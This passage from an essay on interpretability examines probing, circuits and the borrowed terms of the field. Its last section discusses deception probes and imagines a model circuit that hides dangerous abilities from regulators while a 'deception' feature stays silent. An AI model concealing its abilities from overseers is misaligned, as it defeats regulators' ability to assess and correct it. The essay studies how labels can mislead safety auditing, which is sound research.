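Formal circuits share barely more connections with one another than with functional circuits, so the study found no single grammar region in these models. But when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed their own group, which gives some support to the boundary between formal and functional tasks. The same happened when they built circuits from whole components or from single neurons. The effect is small, since a typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of the performance on another formal task. The results might also change with a threshold other than 85%.

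The task about roses matters most for the boundary between syntax and semantics, because it is the only formal task mainly about word meaning. It was closest to the functional tasks about people and objects when measured by overlap, but it belonged with grammar when measured by transfer. One such task is too few to show whether models separate syntax from word meaning.

The study also found that all the circuits shared feedforward blocks at every depth, and that these blocks accounted for most of the connections common to all the tasks. If the tasks had a common first step, those connections would probably be concentrated in the early layers.

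### What a probe's labels can decide

People choose a probe's labels in advance, and different linguistic theories supply different labels. One linguist might label both "drove her crazy" and "made her happy" as a verb, an object and an adjective, while a construction grammarian might label them as two different constructions. If the activations preserve the words and their order, a probe trained on either set of labels could score well. High scores on both would show that the activations contain enough information for either description, but not which description matches the network's computation, let alone which theory of English is right.

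Researchers could learn more from experiments in which the theories predict different results. For example, they could train a model further on sentences with an unusual word order, such as "made happy her", using only the verb "make". If the model relies on one general pattern, it should also come to prefer "drove crazy her". If it stores the two constructions separately, "drive" should change much less. Construction grammarians recognise general patterns as well as specific ones, so some change in "drive" would not refute their theory. Researchers would therefore need to measure how far the new order spreads, from verbs close to "make" in meaning to verbs that share only its syntax.

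## Criticism of loose metaphor in interpretability, and the defence

Even if linguists agreed about the levels, interpretability researchers could borrow terms from other fields, and many do. The researchers who popularised the word "circuit" compared their work to biology and to software. If one of these analogies helps researchers predict more about networks than the linguistic one does, they have more reason to let it guide their work.

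### Cells, organs and brains

In a 2020 article called "Zoom In", Chris Olah and colleagues presented the study of circuits as a "cellular biology of deep learning". Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, returns to this analogy and the condition attached to it. Biologists can study cells in general because the cells of different species have many parts in common. If every species had its own kinds of parts, biologists would have to settle for studying a few important species. Likewise, research on circuits is most useful if different networks learn similar features and circuits, a hypothesis that Olah calls universality. The analogy depends on this hypothesis, which could turn out to be false, though Olah reports that many features do seem to recur across vision models.

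An analogy with anatomy also suggested an experiment. In 2021, Voss and colleagues compared single circuits to tiny veins and asked whether networks also have anything like a heart or a respiratory system. They found that in networks with separate branches, similar neurons were grouped in the same branch, although this pattern broke down in later layers.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends a framework from neuroscience, the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. A cash register adds prices (the computational level), perhaps by adding decimal digits and carrying (the algorithmic level), using gears or silicon (the level of implementation). For a language model, the corresponding claims might be that it completes sentences grammatically, that it finds the subject and matches the verb to it, and that certain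 neurons encode the subject's number. All three claims concern syntax, so Marr's levels are not linguistic levels. "Higher-level processing" can therefore mean different things depending on which set of levels the writer means.

The comparison with living things is now so common that *Interpretability through two lenses* calls it a trope and asks for more recognition of physics-like alternatives.

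### A network as a compiled program

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, works out a different analogy in more detail. A compiled program is one that a computer has translated from readable code into numerical instructions. Reverse engineers try to recover how such a program works without the original code. Olah lists the correspondences:

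| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Compiled program | Parameters |
| Processor, or software that acts as one | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable, or location in memory | Neuron, or direction in the activations |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same from one input to the next, like a program's instructions, while activations change, like the contents of its memory. The architecture determines what the parameters do, as a processor determines what an instruction does. A variable is a piece of memory with its own meaning, such as a customer's age. Compiled programs usually lack the variables' names, so a reverse engineer has to work out where in memory each variable is and what it stands for. Researchers looking for learned features have the same two tasks.

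The analogy also suggests a way to understand a system with too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. Programs also have vast numbers of possible inputs, but programmers understand a program by reading its code, which is much shorter than a list of everything the program could do.

Olah derives a more specific prediction from how processors handle memory. Processors operate on bytes, groups of eight binary digits, so programs usually store related digits together. Similarly, many network layers apply an activation function to each neuron separately, for example by setting negative values to zero. Olah argues that this should make learned features in those layers more likely to line up with single neurons.

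Two neurons are enough to show why. Suppose feature A has strength 2 and feature B has strength −1, and the network needs to remove the negative value. If each feature has its own neuron, the activation is $(2, -1)$, and the function turns it into $(2, 0)$. A is unchanged and B is gone. Now let A point along $(1, 1)$ and B along $(1, -1)$:

$$2 \times (1, 1) - 1 \times (1, -1) = (1, 3)$$

Neither number is negative, so the function changes nothing and B stays at −1. The function can treat the features separately only in the first arrangement. No such function acts directly on the running list of numbers to which a transformer's layers add their results. Apart from details of how the network rescales this list, one could rotate all the activations, adjust the parameters to match, and leave the model's output unchanged. We therefore have much less reason to expect features to line up with neurons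 in this list.

The linguistic analogy makes no such prediction. Knowing that a model represents plural subjects does not help predict whether the information is in one neuron or spread over hundreds, or whether this differs between parts of the network.

The prediction is only partly successful, since many neurons are polysemantic, which Olah acknowledges is a serious problem. The last row of the table is also less strict than it looks, because it allows a variable to be a neuron or a direction, so the analogy as a whole can hold whichever researchers find. The arithmetic above gives the same prediction without mentioning bytes, so the argument no longer depends on the program analogy, though the analogy may have helped in finding it.

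### Naming a thing after what one hopes it does

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer would like part of a program to do. In his best-known example, quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes what the program is supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

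*Truly Part of You*, from the Sequences, describes another of McDermott's targets: programs that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two named items. If "STATE-OF-MIND" is renamed "G1073", the program works exactly as before but looks much less knowledgeable, because the item never contained anything except its name.

Interpretability researchers are in a somewhat better position because they name things that training has produced. A learned feature keeps its activations and effects even if they delete its label, so they can check the label against both. They still have to do this, since labels can be wrong, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example in its title.

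Mitchell argues that such words, even when experts use them as shorthand, mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their systems. Mitchell extends the warning to the names of tests. After machines beat the human score on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its name, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading, although the test covered only a narrow version of that ability. Probing has the same weakness, since a high score on predicting the subject's number counted as evidence of semantics only because Jawahar and colleagues' test suite classed that task as semantic.

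### Words with more than one meaning

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, distinguish three ways in which researchers misuse language. The first is the suggestive definition, which gives a new technical term an everyday meaning that nobody has argued for, as when a method is said to have "curiosity" or "fear". Later papers must then confuse their readers either by using the term or by replacing it. The second is overloading existing terms. "Deconvolution" once meant reversing a convolution, but in deep learning it came to mean a different operation. The third is the use of "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack many meanings together, among which Lipton and Steinhardt include "interpretability" itself.

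"Feature" has several meanings in interpretability, even apart from its linguistic sense. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it can mean a neuron, a direction in the activations, an item in an SAE's dictionary or a node in a circuit. "The model has a feature for subjects" can therefore be any of four claims, and an experiment that supports one may refute another. A neuron that responds only to subjects would be surprising, but a direction that separates subjects from objects would not.

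The name of the field is ambiguous too. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

| Use | What counts |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's insides |
| Narrow cultural | Research from one particular community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research |

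Under the narrow technical definition, changing an activation to see whether "bark" becomes "barks" can be mechanistic, but training a probe for plurals is not. Under the narrow cultural definition, whether work is mechanistic depends on who did it. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the field's history. Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Researchers then brought the term to work on language, where others had been studying the insides of networks since about 2016. The newcomers often reinvented existing methods and repeated old disputes, such as whether a correlation shows that a model uses what a probe finds. Because the term was vague, people who searched for "mechanistic" work could miss a decade of relevant experiments under another name.

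*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) examines the metaphor of carving networks "at their joints". Some researchers hope to do this, which implies that each network has one natural division into parts. If so, it is a problem when a larger SAE splits one feature into several, because at most one of the two results can be right. The paper replies that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the true division of an animal. Similarly, one division of a network may be useful for controlling its output and another for understanding how it generalises. On this view, a description by linguistic level could be legitimate even if a network also divides in other ways, but it would still have to support predictions and interventions.

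*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) makes a sharper criticism. It introduces the word "glosslighting" for using a term's everyday and technical meanings together to make a strong claim that one can later deny. For example, someone might announce that a network "understands syntax" and, when challenged, say they only meant that a probe scored 84%. A writer can also make misleading claims about linguistic levels by drifting from one meaning to the other without noticing.

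### Two sentences with neutral labels

McDermott's remedy works on published sentences as well as programs. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, summarise the order claim about BERT as "surface-level features recognized first, followed by syntactic features, and semantic features recognized last". With neutral labels, this becomes:

> G1 features recognized first, followed by G2 features, and G3 features recognized last.

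Now the sentence has no content until someone defines the labels. For Jawahar and colleagues' study, the definitions are its three lists of tasks (for G2, the depth of the syntax tree, the phrases at its top and swapped neighbouring words). "Recognized" needs replacing too, because the study measured what probes could read from BERT, not what BERT did with it. This leaves:

> Probes score highest on the G1 tasks at layers 3 and 4, on the G2 tasks at layers 6 to 9, and on the G3 tasks at layers 6 to 12.

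This version is true, makes the overlap between G2 and G3 obvious, and no longer suggests that BERT derives G3 from G2. In linguistics, the meaning of a sentence depends on its syntax, so readers of the original wording may easily assume that BERT has to find the syntax first, but the best layers for a set of probes don't show this.

The neutral version lists only three tasks, so it also loses the original sentence's predictions about other tasks. Researchers can use the word "syntactic" to identify new tasks that the claim should cover, such as distinguishing passive sentences from active ones. The original sentence therefore implies that a probe for passives should also do best in the middle layers. Testing this broader claim requires tasks that were not on the original list.

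Davies and Khakzar also use the term "semantic interpretation" for research into which properties networks represent and how these contribute to behaviour. One of their examples is whether language models represent syntactic dependencies, so research on syntax counts as "semantic". Replacing the term with "G4" would leave the definition clear and keep readers from mistaking it for the study of word meaning.

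### Why researchers keep borrowing

Few critics want to ban borrowed terms. Lipton and Steinhardt say that the comparisons behind them can be a fruitful source of inspiration if writers qualify them properly. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, for confining its comparison with sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a humbler metaphor, comparing language models to libraries, can mislead, because models reorganise and recombine information in ways that libraries do not.

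A young science also has to use some concepts before it can define them well. Olah considers several definitions of "feature". If a feature is a property that people can describe, the definition excludes anything in a network that people don't yet understand. If it is any function of the input, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation divides into, or as whatever would get its own neuron if the network had enough neurons. Neither definition is precise, but rejecting the others has made it clearer what a good definition must do. Olah compares this process to the way mathematicians revise their definitions in Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*.

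Analogies can also suggest experiments that researchers might not otherwise try. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a study of mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When the researchers briefly silenced the relevant region in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each half could therefore maintain the plan and help to restore it in the other.

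Researchers could adapt this design to subject-verb agreement by erasing the subject's grammatical number from the activation at the verb's position in an early layer and checking whether it returns in later ones. If it does, attention might have copied it again from the subject's position. In that case, erasing it there too should prevent the recovery. This experiment would show how the parts of the network depend on one another, which probing each layer cannot do.

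Established terms also have a practical advantage over new labels such as "G0034". A researcher who studies "subjects" can use sentences that linguists have already annotated, compare the results with those for other models, and learn from known difficult cases such as "scissors".

The structural probe is the best example of a borrowed concept that became a measurement. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* recalls four standards that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for turning an everyday concept into a scientific one: similarity to the original, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The probe does well on all four. It uses the trees that linguists draw, predicts a number for every pair of words, led to further work including the polar probe, and needs only one matrix. If "syntax tree" were renamed "tree G", anyone could still test the claim, because the formula and the procedure for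 drawing the tree would stay the same.

The probe measures how well the distances can be read from the activations, not whether the network builds or uses a tree. Olah gives a parallel from vision, in which a layer may detect snouts, fur and eyes but not yet dog heads. A linear probe for dog heads will still succeed there, because those parts together predict a dog head very well. Similarly, a probe might recover part of a syntax tree from parts of speech and word positions before the network has combined them.

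### Explicit standards for explanations

Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of its definition of the field. That definition also requires an explanation to concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, and describe causes and effects step by step.

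They distinguish two ways in which an explanation can fit a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's:

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{for each layer } i$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's activation at layer $i$, and $s_i$ is the explanation's prediction of that activation. For example, an explanation of Pythia's verb agreement that always used a single step called "find the subject" might predict the right verbs, but it would not be explanatorily faithful, because Pythia computes agreement in several ways.

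Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that every model has a unique ideal explanation, in which case linguistic levels would either belong to that explanation or not. This conflicts with Williams and colleagues' view that several divisions of a network can be equally legitimate, so that levels might suit some purposes and not others. On either view, an explanation fails if it predicts the wrong result of an intervention.

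Hu and colleagues break the path from a finding to a mechanism into smaller steps. Their principles lead to these questions about the claim that BERT's middle layers "do syntax":

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Would a different probe or score select the same layers? |
| Object | Is a layer the right unit, or is it a neuron, a direction or a circuit? |
| Use | Does BERT use the information that the probes find there? |
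| Role | What do the layers do with it: find the subject, copy its number or choose the verb? |
| Organisation | Which other parts depend on the result? |
| Stability | Is it the same in a BERT trained from a different random start? |

Most of the evidence about layers concerns what can be measured in them, and even those findings vary. Finding out what a network uses requires interventions, and their results can be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had apparently disturbed other regions too. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable part of the attention mechanism, so an intervention that leaves grammatical agreement intact doesn't prove that the disabled part had no role in it.

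This framework is the strongest recent answer to loose metaphor because it lists the missing experiments instead of just objecting to the words. Researchers can keep the linguistic terms, using "do syntax" to name the hypothesis, as long as they don't treat the name as an answer to the later questions.

### When the label is "deception"

Mistaking a label for a mechanism matters more when people rely on the label for safety. A wrong claim about relative clauses may waste a researcher's time, but developers hope to use the same methods to detect lies. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to use a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Lying usually requires asserting something one doesn't believe, as Williams and colleagues explain. A probe that separates true from false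 statements doesn't show that the model believes anything, or that the model would use the information to generate text.

The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann made this objection, and also found that the probes generalised poorly. Their criticism of the wording led directly to better experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who built new datasets and used interventions to test whether the information affected the model's output.

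Even an accurate label may be too broad to act on. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that conceal information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from people with chest pain and sends them to emergency care instead. A developer who removed every circuit labelled "deceptive" would remove the dangerous one, but also the two that protect people.

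A feature can also fail to respond to much of what its label covers, as the "brain sciences" feature did. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to lying characters in stories but stay inactive while the model concealed its own abilities. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. An auditor may feel reassured to read that "the deception feature" stayed inactive throughout a test. If the report called it "feature 4,217", the auditor would probably ask what evidence connects that feature with the model's own deceptions.
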